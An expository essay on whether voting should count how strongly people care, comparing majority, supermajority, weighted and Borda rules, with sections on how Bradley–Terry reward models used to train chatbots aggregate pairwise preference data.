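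Suppose forty tenants live in damp flats that are making their children ill. They gave up hope of repairs long ago, so each wants them only mildly, with a strength of 1. Sixty neighbours dread months of scaffolding, and each opposes the repairs with a strength of 2. If votes are weighted by strength of feeling, the repairs are rejected by 120 to 40, although the tenants have far more at stake.

The repairs also lose, 60 to 40, when every vote counts equally. The gap between how strongly people feel and how much they have at stake is therefore a reason to distrust weighting votes by strength of feeling, but it doesn't support equal votes. It could just as well support giving people influence in proportion to their stakes, as some democratic theorists propose.

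Someone would then have to decide what the stakes are. Scanlon himself found the reasons for an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. We might call the repairs urgent because our standard includes health, and include health because cases like this one seem urgent. We would also overrule the tenants' own account of how much they care, which is awkward for anyone who starts from the idea that citizens have equal authority.

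### Rights, exemptions and supermajorities

Defenders of equal votes can protect badly affected minorities by limiting what a majority may do. A bill of rights, for example, would keep a ban on religious services off the ballot. Judges would not need to measure how much the worshippers would suffer, and someone who attended out of habit would be protected as much as the most devout member. Rawls thought these limits were easier to justify than unequal votes, because they restrict everyone's political power equally and make everyone's other liberties more secure.

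An exemption leaves the majority's law in place but excuses some people from it, as when a country with conscription excuses pacifists. Rawls denied that the law must always give way to conscience, because equal liberty sometimes requires the state to forbid a religious practice, such as human sacrifice. Exemptions may also make strength of feeling matter again, because a tribunal may have to judge whether a pacifist's objection is sincere. And they help only when a law can apply to some people and not others, so they could not help the forty in the town without a library.

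A supermajority rule makes change harder. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal passes only if more than two-thirds of voters support it, and otherwise the existing arrangement stays. Neither side of a 60/40 split can reach that level, so the status quo wins whoever cares more:

| Status quo | Gain to each of the sixty from A | Gain to each of the forty from B | Larger total gain | Winner under the two-thirds rule |
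|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 3 | B, 120 to 60 | B |
| A | 1 | 3 | B, 120 to 60 | A |
| B | 3 | 1 | A, 180 to 40 | B |
| A | 3 | 1 | A, 180 to 40 | A |

The rule protects the forty when they want to keep what they have, but it doesn't help them when they want a change. Nitzan and Nitzan note that people usually find a departure from majority rule plausible when the options have very different and irreversible long-term effects. A town that postpones a library can build it later, but it can't restore a medieval church after demolishing it. This argument is based on the stakes, so it holds even if few residents feel strongly about the church.

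A utilitarian could also choose the required majority by making an assumption about strength. If each opponent of a change loses r times as much as each supporter gains, the change raises the total only when the share of voters in favour is greater than

$$q = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The threshold is half when r is 1, two-thirds when r is 2 and three-quarters when r is 3. A two-thirds rule is therefore right from a utilitarian point of view if opponents of change typically lose twice as much as supporters gain. There may be other reasons for the rule, such as stability, but the threshold stays the same even when supporters have more to gain. Rawls warned that entrenched minorities can use constitutional limits to preserve illicit advantages. If the tenants needed a two-thirds vote to make their landlords repair the flats, the landlords would need only a third of the votes to stop them.

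Rights are better targeted than supermajority rules, but someone has to choose them. A constitution that guaranteed freedom of worship but not decent housing would protect the worshippers and leave the tenants in damp flats. To choose which rights to include, its drafters must judge that some losses are worse than others, which Robbins would have called a judgement of value. Defenders of equal votes can reply that this is still safer than weighting votes by strength of preference, because drafters can make the judgement publicly and in general terms, before anyone knows who will benefit in a particular dispute.

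Rights also leave most ordinary decisions to the majority, and equal votes don't guarantee an equal share of victories. In one of Miller's examples, five people vote on three issues. Two are on the winning side every time, while each of the other three wins once and loses twice, so most of the group is outvoted on most issues. Rawls thought that people accept majority rule on the condition that the burden of injustice falls fairly evenly on different groups in the long run. He doubted that minorities who had suffered injustice for many years still had a duty to obey unjust laws.

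But a group can lose every vote on libraries and bus routes without suffering the kind of injustice Rawls had in mind. A town could let the forty decide two votes in every five without measuring how strongly anyone feels. Unless the forty could choose which two, however, they might get their way on a bus shelter and still lose the library.

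## The view that strength of preference must count

If a town lets the forty decide two votes in five, the library vote may not be one of the two. People who think strength of preference must count want the decision itself to depend on how much each side has at stake. Utilitarians want this because it raises the total gain, while other philosophers think it unfair for people with little at stake to decide for people with a great deal at stake.

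### The utilitarian case and its threshold

Utilitarians judge a decision only by how much it benefits the people it affects. The library would give the residents a total benefit of 120 units and the pool 60, so on this view the town should build the library. Harsanyi's theorem is one argument for adding gains in this way. A simpler argument is to imagine a newcomer who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the hundred residents. The pool gives her a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit, an average gain of 0.6, and the library gives her a 40% chance of gaining 3 units, an average gain of 1.2.

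The same calculation works for any split. Let M people prefer one option and gain $s_M$ each on average, and let a smaller number m prefer the other and gain $s_m$ each on average. The minority's total gain is larger when $m\,s_m > M\,s_M$, or

$$\frac{s_m}{s_M} > \frac{M}{m}$$

By the standard of average utility, the minority should therefore win when the ratio of its average strength of preference to the majority's is greater than the ratio of majority to minority voters. The threshold is 1.04 at 51 to 49, 1.5 at 60 to 40, 3 at 75 to 25 and 9 at 90 to 10. This test can be applied using each group's average, without knowing each person's gain. The planner in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, for instance, knows only how strength is distributed among each candidate's supporters.

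Sometimes the argument for counting strength of preference doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes a pub that asks its customers to vote on three questions: whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of the customers desperately want football, another third are strictly opposed to an entrance fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two-thirds slightly favour the opposite. Majority rule therefore results in golf, an entrance fee and smoking, so nobody comes.

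Suppose each customer's main issue is worth 3 to her and the other two are worth 1 each. Majority rule gives her 2, while letting the minority win each vote gives her 3. Every customer is better off by her own reckoning when the minority wins, so even Robbins would have no objection. On each issue, a minority member's preference is three times as strong as a majority member's, and the majority is twice as large, so the threshold also favors the minority.

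### Dahl's problem and the reply of Kendall and Carey

The American political scientist Robert Dahl made strength of preference a standard problem of democratic theory in 1956, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*. He imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers x and a minority almost as large that very strongly prefers y. He wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care roughly equally might find it intolerable in this case, and that probably nobody would defend it in every situation.

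Dahl thought that neither the courts' power to strike down laws nor the equal representation of the states in the Senate protected minorities of this kind, though Americans often credit their constitution with protecting them. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned student notes on the book, quotes his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules".

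These two institutions fall short because they give a fixed advantage to certain people or certain claims, while strength of preference changes from one issue to the next. Every state has two senators, so a resident of a small state has extra weight on every issue, including those she doesn't care about. A court decides whether a law breaches a right, and a law can make a minority miserable without breaching one. Dahl's conclusion is too broad if it also covers rules that let voters spend more of a limited budget on the issues they care about, because those rules are designed to register strength of preference.

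Dahl believed that minorities are protected mainly by a social consensus on basic values, which rules out most intolerable options before anyone votes. He thought democracy could not cope when two equally large groups held strong and opposite convictions, as before the American Civil War. His view may explain why some democracies last, but such a consensus gives little protection to a minority whose claims fall outside it.

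Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, start with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and will grudgingly join in anything other than conversation. They write that some theorists find it obvious that Mr Smith should get his way, because it is fairer and because it avoids a quarrel.

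Kendall and Carey did not want intense preferences to get "the green light" merely for being intense. They pointed out that Dahl gave no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in his example, although he did appeal to stability. They asked how people who care to different degrees can keep cooperating. A government that ignores strength of feeling loses cooperation it could have had, and they thought this made it unstable and self-defeating. In their view, a well-built political system lets each side predict correctly how the other will react. They did not think ordinary voters could be expected to make such predictions in an election, so they looked to legislators, who spend their days talking to constituents, lobbyists and one another.

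This answer relies on how people will react, which is a poor guide to how much they have at stake. Kendall and Carey thought the American system probably deserved an A+ for how accurately it let politicians predict reactions before the Civil War, since they had plenty of warning that the conflict over slavery could break up the Union. But the people held in slavery had no representatives, and they had more at stake than anyone. This answer would also serve the tenants in damp flats badly, because a group that has given up hope is unlikely to make trouble.

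Elected politicians seem to take some account of strength of preference. In Seth Hill's model in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), candidates infer it from actions that take voters' time, effort or money, such as writing, making personal contact or donating, and so they sometimes side with an intense minority. Turnout may have a similar effect. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski 2024) quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that people who care less are less likely to vote or to try to persuade others. If all forty library supporters vote, they win if fewer than forty of the sixty people on the other side do. However, a donation is a smaller sacrifice for a rich supporter than for a poor one, and a trip to the polls is harder for someone who works nights. Shapiro's worry about people with both intense preferences and abundant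 resources applies here too.

### When ignoring strength costs nothing in expectation

A town clerk who has only the ballots can't tell whether the minority passes the threshold. If she expects the same average gain, s, on both sides, the majority's expected total is Ms and the minority's is ms. The majority's total is larger for any positive s, so without further information she would do best to follow the count.

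The argument also works if she has no idea which side cares more, provided she can measure both sides' gains in a common unit, perhaps a year of healthy life, that is not itself one side's gain. If the two sides are equally likely to have the larger gain of 3, the pool leads by 120 to 80 on average, as the majority's choice did in the earlier pair of 60/40 votes. A separate unit avoids the earlier puzzle in which the answer depended on whose gain served as the measure. A strict sceptic would deny that such a unit exists, so only people who accept interpersonal comparison can use this defence of majority rule.

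The political scientist Douglas Rae reached a similar result in 1969 with a different argument. He considered people who must choose a voting rule before they know which issues will arise or which side they will take. Each wants to maximize the probability that the decision will match her preference. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) call this probability her responsiveness in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that simple majority rule is the only rule that does best by Rae's standard.

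The sum of everyone's responsiveness is the expected number of people who get their way. Majority rule satisfies the larger side in every vote, so no other rule can satisfy more people. With nine voters, a two-thirds rule gives a different result from majority rule only when five want a change and four don't, and then it satisfies four people instead of five.

With three voters who are each equally likely to want either option, independently of the others, the figures are:

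| Rule | Average chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 75% |
| One person decides | 66.7% |
| Change only if all three agree | 62.5% |

Rae's standard counts every success as equally valuable. If getting one's way is worth 1 on every issue, as in one of Nakada and colleagues' illustrations, responsiveness equals expected utility. But in the pub example, majority rule gives each customer two wins out of three and still leaves her worse off than one win would. The Rae–Taylor result therefore supports majority rule on utilitarian grounds only if people have no reason to expect their losses to matter more than their wins.

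Manski shows that some assumption about strength of preference is unavoidable. He considers a compulsory vote between the status quo and a new proposal, with everybody's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone is at 0.8 now and 60% vote for the proposal. Each supporter can gain at most 0.2, but each opponent could lose as much as 0.8. Average utility under the proposal could be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.92, so the vote doesn't reveal whether the proposal would be an improvement.

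The midpoint of that range is 0.7, so a planner who expects the midpoint should keep the status quo even though 60% voted against it. A planner who wants to limit the worst possible mistake should also keep it, because wrongly keeping the status quo would lose at most 0.12 in average utility, while wrongly adopting the proposal could lose 0.32. Manski proves that both planners should adopt a proposal only if its vote share exceeds the average utility of the status quo, which here means more than 80%. This rule matches majority rule when the status quo has an average utility of 0.5.

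Manski's rule needs a scale with a definite top and bottom, which the threshold doesn't require. But it shows that someone who doesn't know how strong preferences are won't always expect them to be equally strong. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato has called it "a mild assumption" that majority voting and the utilitarian standard agree. Manski is less optimistic, and he has good reason to be when people already know that one side could lose more than the other.

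The clerk also has to ask how strongly the larger and smaller sides care, not just how strongly each project's supporters do. Suppose supporters of the pool and supporters of the library are equally likely to be the smaller side, and each person on the smaller side gains 3 if their project wins, while each person on the larger side gains 1. Before the vote, the two projects' supporters have the same expected strength of preference. If the vote is then 60 to 40, majority rule produces a total gain of 60. A rule that tosses a coin unless one side has two-thirds of the votes produces 90 on average, and nobody can gain under it by voting against her own preference.

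Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to misreport their preferences. They find that majority rule gives the highest expected utility in many settings, but in some settings where people's preferences are correlated, another of these rules is better for everyone.

### Weighting votes when group averages are known

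Officials who know roughly how much a decision matters to different groups can do better than counting every vote equally. Suppose a planned road would make each of 40 people who live beside the route better or worse off by 3 units, and each of 60 people elsewhere better or worse off by 1. Eight of the nearby residents and all 60 of the others support the road, and the other 32 nearby residents oppose it. If everyone has one vote, the road wins by 68 to 32. If nearby residents have three votes each, it loses by 96 to 84. The second result is better overall, because the road would make its opponents worse off by 96 units in total and its supporters better off by 84.

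This is a weighted majority rule. The philosopher and economist Marc Fleurbaey extended the Rae–Taylor result to such rules. If success is worth more to some voters than to others, the total expected gain is the sum of each voter's responsiveness multiplied by what success is worth to her. Nakada and colleagues show that this sum is largest when each voter's weight is proportional to that value. Simple majority rule is the special case in which success is worth the same to everyone. If the weights are based on group averages, the equal-strength assumption has to hold within each group, so the road's nearby opponents must care roughly as much as its nearby supporters.

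The officials can't take the weights from the voters' own claims, because in a single vote between two options everyone has a reason to say that she cares enormously. Kim (2013) reports in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* that he and Yaron Azrieli proved that, with two options, no rule under which people report honestly does better than the best rule based on simple votes.

Similar reasoning applies to councils whose members represent states of different sizes. *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (Kikuchi, 2022) reports that Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson worked out the voting weights that maximise total expected utility. Weights should be proportional to population if the citizens of a state tend to agree, because a state with nine times the population then has about nine times as much to gain. If citizens form their views independently, most of their preferences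 cancel out, so the larger state's typical net gain is only about three times as large and weights should be proportional to the square root of population.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

Fairness can also be a reason to weight votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stakes in it. In the applications they have in mind, strong feeling alone doesn't give anyone extra power. The tenants who have stopped hoping for repairs would therefore have more say than the neighbours who dread the scaffolding.

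Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that citizens deserve equal respect but deny that this always requires equal votes. They argue that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes disrespect the people with more at stake by letting those less concerned impose their will on them. They also appeal to autonomy. If a whole nation voted on where each village put its bus stop, everybody would have the same power, but nobody would have much control over her own surroundings. The principle applies similarly to individual rights, giving a person nearly all the power over what she believes or where she lives because she has nearly all the stakes in it.

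In their view, democracies already distribute votes by stakes, but crudely, by giving some people one vote and others none. Berndt Rasmussen's account of a 2006 referendum in Stockholm shows that this choice can change the result. About 53% of voters in the city approved a permanent congestion charge. In fourteen surrounding municipalities, which held their own votes because their residents also drove into the city, about 60% rejected it. Counted together, the votes would have been about 52.5% against. Giving each voter one vote could not settle the matter, because someone first had to decide whose stakes were large enough for a vote.

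Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle need not lead to the utilitarian result, because they let the weights reflect priority for people who are badly off. For example, we could measure each person's stake by the change in the square root of her well-being. A tenant whose well-being rises from 1 to 4 then has the same stake, 1, as a comfortable neighbour whose well-being falls from 49 to 36, although the tenant gains only 3 and the neighbour loses 13. If everyone votes for her own interests, the winning option always has the larger total of these square roots. The pairwise results also can't form a cycle, provided the weights are recalculated for each pair.

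Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a government able to measure people's stakes could still need a vote, because officials may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing what those people want. A road clearly matters more to people beside it, but some may welcome the shorter journey and others may dread the noise.

Supporters of proportional power disagree about how far justice should affect the weights. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, think a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter's interests, so they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's adjustment for how well off people are. One objection is that owners of large properties and many investments would then have more votes. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest, and that a poor community's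 interest in a site central to its way of life may outweigh a billionaire's interest in an investment. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people.

That admission is awkward for anyone who shares Rawls's concern with equal standing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey limit the problem by accepting equal votes in general elections, where they think citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. They also admit that their principle is a guide and not a ready method. The principle is most convincing for local or specialised decisions where the stakes obviously differ, as with the road, and much less convincing when officials would have to rank citizens' interests across all of politics.

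### What a charge of bias has to show

When majority rule chooses the option with lower average utility in a choice between two options, the minority is always the side that loses out, because majority rule never chooses its option. This alone does not show that majority rule is biased against minorities. If both sides were equally likely to care more, a rule that always chose the minority's option would produce lower utility on average, as the 120 to 80 calculation shows. The charge of bias on these grounds also depends on whether smaller groups tend to care more about the issues in question. To justify reversing the result of a vote, the minority's members must care more by a factor larger than the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's.

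That premise doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A new road may badly affect the few people who live beside it and help everyone else a little. But if a factory poisons the water of sixty households and saves forty others a few pounds a year, the larger group has more to lose. Determining which pattern holds requires evidence about who cares more on real issues, and the answer may differ between road building, religious practice and the style of a chatbot's answers.

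Even when strength counts, it is difficult for a small group to overrule a large one, though critics may still fear otherwise. One person can outweigh ninety-nine only if she has more than ninety-nine times as much at stake as they do on average. Because the majority's strength also counts, adding up strength still supports the ban in the town where ninety people want to ban the services of ten worshippers. A minority facing a hostile and passionate majority is therefore safer with a constitutional right than with a weighted vote.

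A group of ten would defeat a group of ninety if its members really did stand to gain more than nine times as much per person. Utilitarians accept this result, and defenders of political equality don't. But people can't choose on polling day how much they really stand to gain. The fear is justified if voters can set their own weights. In the 60/40 vote, one library supporter could defeat the pool by claiming a gain of 100, even if everyone else reported a gain of 1.

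## The view that comparisons already carry strength of preference

Voters who could set the weight of their own votes would have good reason to exaggerate how much they care. Some defenders of comparison data think nobody needs to ask them, because their choices already show it. Psychologists and statisticians infer strength of preference from how consistently people choose one option over another. Some voting theorists infer it from ranked ballots, by counting how many other options a voter places between two candidates.

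### Measuring strength by consistency

People don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two things twice. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone used these inconsistencies to measure differences in perceived quality. He supposed that a sample of handwriting looks slightly better to a judge on some occasions than on others, and that her impressions of it follow a bell curve. If two samples are close in quality, their curves overlap and she sometimes picks the worse one, but if they are far apart, she almost never does. How often she picks the better sample therefore shows how far apart the two are on her own scale.

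In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the judge's impressions of every sample vary by the same amount, and this amount is the unit of measurement:

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

Here S₁ and S₂ are the values of the two samples, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area below it equals the share of judgements in favour of sample 1. If the judge picks sample 1 in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the samples are one unit apart. At 92% they are two units apart, and at 98% about three. The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a slightly different curve.

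Thurstone's law applies primarily to one person who judges the same pair many times, but he also used it on groups. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* collected one judgement of each pair from each person and pooled the answers, much as AI developers do now. Thurstone thought such pooling was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The town in the 60/40 vote is split in this way. If nobody makes a mistake, 60% choose A, and the formula gives a gap of 0.36 in A's favour, which reflects how many residents are on each side, not how much any of them cares.

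### How noise changes the 60/40 result

The result is different if the residents sometimes choose the option they like less. Suppose they answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, with gains of 1 for each of the sixty and 3 for each of the forty. If σ(t) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), A's expected share of the choices is

$$P(A) = 0.6\,\sigma(\beta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3\beta)$$

At β = 1, each of the sixty has a 27% chance of choosing B by mistake, because the difference is small to her. Each of the forty has only a 5% chance of choosing A. On average, about 16 of the sixty choose B and 2 of the forty choose A, which leaves A with 46% and B with 54%. B, the side with the larger total gain, wins even though nobody has stated how much she cares.

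| β | Chance that one of the sixty chooses A | Chance that one of the forty chooses A | A's overall share | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% | B |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% | B |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 52.9% | A |
| 5 | 99.3% | almost 0% | 59.6% | A |

A takes the lead when β reaches about 1.57. By β = 5, hardly anyone makes a mistake, so the result is close to a headcount and barely reflects the minority's stronger preference. That preference affects the result only because the sixty are unreliable. If we asked each resident many times and kept her usual answer, the mistakes would cancel out and A would win by 60 to 40. The data about each person would be more accurate, but the pooled data would be a worse guide to average utility.

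Even at β = 1, the choices understate strong preferences. B has the larger total gain whenever each of the forty who prefer it gains more than 1.5, but it gets more than half the choices only when each gains more than about 1.71. A large enough majority also wins no matter how much the minority cares. If more than about 68% of residents each gain 1 from A, their choices of A make up over half the total even if everyone else always chooses B.

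At very low β the distortion almost disappears, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so A's share depends mainly on the average gain. But the choices are then close to random. At β = 0.1, A's expected share would be two standard errors below half only after about 4,600 judgements from randomly chosen residents, compared with about 550 at β = 1.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same β. If the forty gained only 1 each but answered three times as reliably, with a β of 3 against 1 for the sixty, the expected shares would be the same, and the more careful group would appear to care more. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an earlier example of a similar difficulty with the things people judge. Judges agree closely about handwriting sample A, less about B and less still about C. They prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons and C to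 B in 71%, yet one difference in quality is 1.5 times the other.

### Typos and dangerous medical advice

How consistently people choose one option may show how easy the difference is to see rather than how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One removes an obvious spelling mistake from an otherwise identical answer, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same importance.

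A defender of the model could reply that the two rates described as "nearly 100%" may differ. Perhaps people choose the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time and the safe medical answer 99.99% of the time. With β = 1, these figures imply differences in value of 4.6 and 9.2, so the medical improvement would count for twice as much. But a developer would need tens of thousands of judgements of the same pair to estimate the second figure well, because only one judgement in 10,000 would favour the other answer. Thurstone warned that proportions of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable. Under his formula, if one person in a hundred changes her answer, the estimated distance changes about eleven times as much at 99% as at 55%.

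More data would not make the reply work, since a factor of two is still far too small. For the medical improvement to count a thousand times as much as the spelling correction, annotators would have to choose the dangerous answer less than once in 10¹⁹⁹⁵ comparisons, and people press the wrong button by mistake far more often than that.

Comparisons can also understate the strength of a preference. If only a doctor would notice that a dose is dangerous, other annotators may choose between the two answers more or less at random, and the model will then assign no value to the improvement. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes to choose can carry extra information about strength, which a chosen-or-rejected label doesn't record. But speed also depends on how easy a difference is to notice, since an annotator may spot a typo in a second and need several minutes to check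 a dose.

Consistency is therefore a reasonable guide to strength when people compare similar things and find large differences easier to see than small ones. Thurstone's handwriting samples nearly meet these conditions, unlike a set of prompts that mixes spelling questions with medical ones.

### Why a fitted reward model follows the Borda rule

When people rank three or more options, their strength of preference may show even if they never make a mistake. Suppose the sixty rank A above B above C. The forty all put B first, but they may put C either second or last:

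| Ranking of the forty | Borda points for A | Borda points for B | Borda points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| B, A, C | 160 | 140 | 0 | A |

A beats B by 60 to 40 in both cases. The Borda rule chooses B in the first case because the forty voters who prefer B put A last, which might mean that they strongly dislike A.

A reward model fitted to unlimited data would choose the same winners, because its scores follow the Borda order if each can be set independently. The proof is short. Let p(x, z) be the share of people who prefer x to z, let r(x) be the score of x, and suppose that all pairs come up equally often. If the developers raise r(x) slightly, the average training penalty changes in proportion to the sum of σ(r(x) − r(z)) − p(x, z) over all options z. At the best fit, a small change in r(x) makes no difference, so this sum is zero and

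$$\sum_z p(x,z) = \sum_z \sigma(r(x)-r(z))$$

Both sides count the comparison of x with itself as a tie, worth one half. Apart from that half, the left side is the number of Borda points x receives per person. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so an option with more Borda points must have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Under the equation, the model reproduces each option's average success, but not necessarily each pairwise result. When the forty rank B, C, A, the fitted score of B is 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's. The model then predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% do. Everyone prefers B to C, and these wins raise B's score above A's.

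Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern to argue against RLHF in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. A majority ranks blue first, but red gets 7 Borda points to blue's 6. The paper proposes replacing RLHF with a method that approximates maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. Because blue beats both other options, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Developers would also end up with blue if they reduced the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting, because the fitted scores would then follow the number of majority contests each option wins.

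Both alternatives remove whatever the extra rankings might have shown about strength of preference. Whether red's victory is a mistake therefore depends on whether the two people who put blue last actually care more.

### Maskin's case for letting positions count

Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that positions are evidence of strength and that Arrow was wrong to exclude them. He accepts one common reason for Arrow's independence condition, which is that it stops similar candidates from splitting the vote. His example has three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries:

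| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40% of the vote. But 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, and Kasich would have won if Rubio's supporters had ranked him first. Arrow's condition rules out such results, but Maskin thinks it is too strict. If a voter ranks z between x and y, she probably sees a larger difference between x and y than if she ranks z below both.

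To prove this, Maskin imagines an observer who doesn't know a voter's values and has no reason to treat the three options differently. Suppose the voter values them at 10, 6 and 1, but the observer doesn't know which value belongs to which option. If z has the middle value, the difference between x and y is 9. If z has the lowest, the difference is 4, and if z has the highest, it is 5. Whatever the three numbers are, the difference between x and y is largest when z is in the middle, so it is also larger on average. Maskin shows that the observer can't infer anything else about these differences without knowing more about how the values are distributed.

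Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person orders them and how many options that person places between them. This still excludes plurality rule and runoff elections, because Rubio's supporters don't rank him between Kasich and Trump. Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets the weaker condition together with a few others. These other conditions require a rule to work for every set of rankings, treat voters alike and options alike, respond positively when an option rises in someone's ranking, and avoid sudden jumps. They also require that if separate groups of voters all produce the same strict ranking, its top option wins when the groups vote together.

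The result depends on this last condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy weakened forms of independence. Maskin describes one of them that meets all his conditions except the one about separate groups. Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum, with shares of voters instead of whole numbers. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters by requiring that small changes in voters' preferences don't have too large an effect.

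Maskin has shown that positions in a ranking contain some information about strength of preference, but not that a gap of two places is worth twice as much as a gap of one. That ratio holds on average if each person's values for the options are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. With three options, the expected values are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the steps are equal. A voter who loves one candidate and is almost indifferent among the rest doesn't fit this pattern.

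Maskin acknowledges that the Borda rule also compares people, since one person who ranks x two places above y cancels out two people who rank y one place above x. He points out that none of his conditions involves such a comparison by itself and that it follows only from combining them. He agrees with Robbins that it is unclear how to measure utilities directly, and he prefers to infer strength of preference from rankings because people would have even more reason to exaggerate if they reported it themselves.

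### How near-duplicates distort positions

Maskin's observer has no reason to treat the options differently, but the people who put options on a ballot usually know a lot about them. Suppose the library's supporters add a slightly smaller library, C, to the choice between the pool and the library, B. The sixty rank pool, library, smaller library, and the forty rank library, smaller library, pool. These are the same rankings that gave B its victory by 140 to 120, but B would win with them even if everyone had the same amount to gain, so adding C gives us no information about how much anyone cares.

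More copies make the effect larger. If there are k smaller libraries, each slightly worse than the last, the library wins whenever its supporters' share of the vote is greater than

$$\frac{1}{k+2}$$

With nine copies of a candidate on the ballot, his ten supporters out of a hundred voters can defeat ninety opponents, by 910 points to 900. Maskin's condition prevents a similar candidate from harming an ally by splitting the vote, but it lets her help him by widening the gap in rank between him and his rival.

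The forty can also create a gap without adding anything to the ballot. If they honestly rank B, A, C, the pool wins by 160 to 140. If they pretend to like A least, the library wins by 140 to 120. The sixty could respond by ranking B last, and then the positions would reflect tactics more than strength of preference.

Near-duplicates are common in AI training because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. A response's Borda score depends on which other responses the developers compare it with, so the number of paraphrases can affect which answer the reward model favours. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The method requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and its guarantee assumes that people's choices change only gradually as responses become more alike.

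A typo can break that assumption. If C is a copy of B with one spelling mistake, almost everyone will prefer B to C, even though the two are nearly identical. B then gains a point from nearly every annotator. The problem that Whitfill and Slocum found with choice frequencies therefore affects Borda scores too, because a trivial win adds as many points as an important one.

Another difficulty is that Borda rewards options that few people rank low. Halpern and colleagues report that critics think this favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A minority can help defeat an option it can't stand by ranking it low, but it can't show that it wants its first choice much more than its second. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) proposes a more general version of the Borda rule that also uses information about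 which of a person's preferences are stronger. This version could distinguish such cases, but only because people would have to supply more than a ranking.

### The costs of majority, Borda and plurality rule

Nitzan and Nitzan compare voting rules by how badly each breaks a principle that another respects. When majority rule chooses A and the Borda rule chooses B, they measure majority rule's violation as B's lead in Borda points divided by B's total points, and the Borda rule's violation as A's lead in votes divided by A's votes. When the forty rank B, C, A, the violation is 20/140, or 14%, for majority rule and 20/60, or 33%, for the Borda rule. By this standard, the town should follow the majority.

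Nitzan and Nitzan simulated 100,000 sets of rankings for each of many combinations of 3 to 10 options and 3 to 10,001 voters. Majority rule had the lower average cost in every combination. In large electorates, it had the lower cost in about 59% of disagreements with three options and 68% with ten. However, the average costs could be very close, differing by only 0.001 with three options and 10,001 voters. When they made the same comparison between majority rule and plurality rule, using first places as the sign of strength, plurality rule did better. They suggest that a rule that lets voters express less does less damage to the principle it breaks. They also warn against concluding that plurality rule is better than the Borda rule. Both rules take some account of strength and both can override a majority, so these two measures of cost can't be used to compare them.

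These results depend heavily on how Nitzan and Nitzan define cost. Under their definition, adding an option that nobody wants can make majority rule look better. Suppose the town adds a fourth option that everyone ranks last. A and B each gain 100 points, so the cost of majority rule falls from 14% (20/140) to 8% (20/240), while the cost of the Borda rule stays at 33%.

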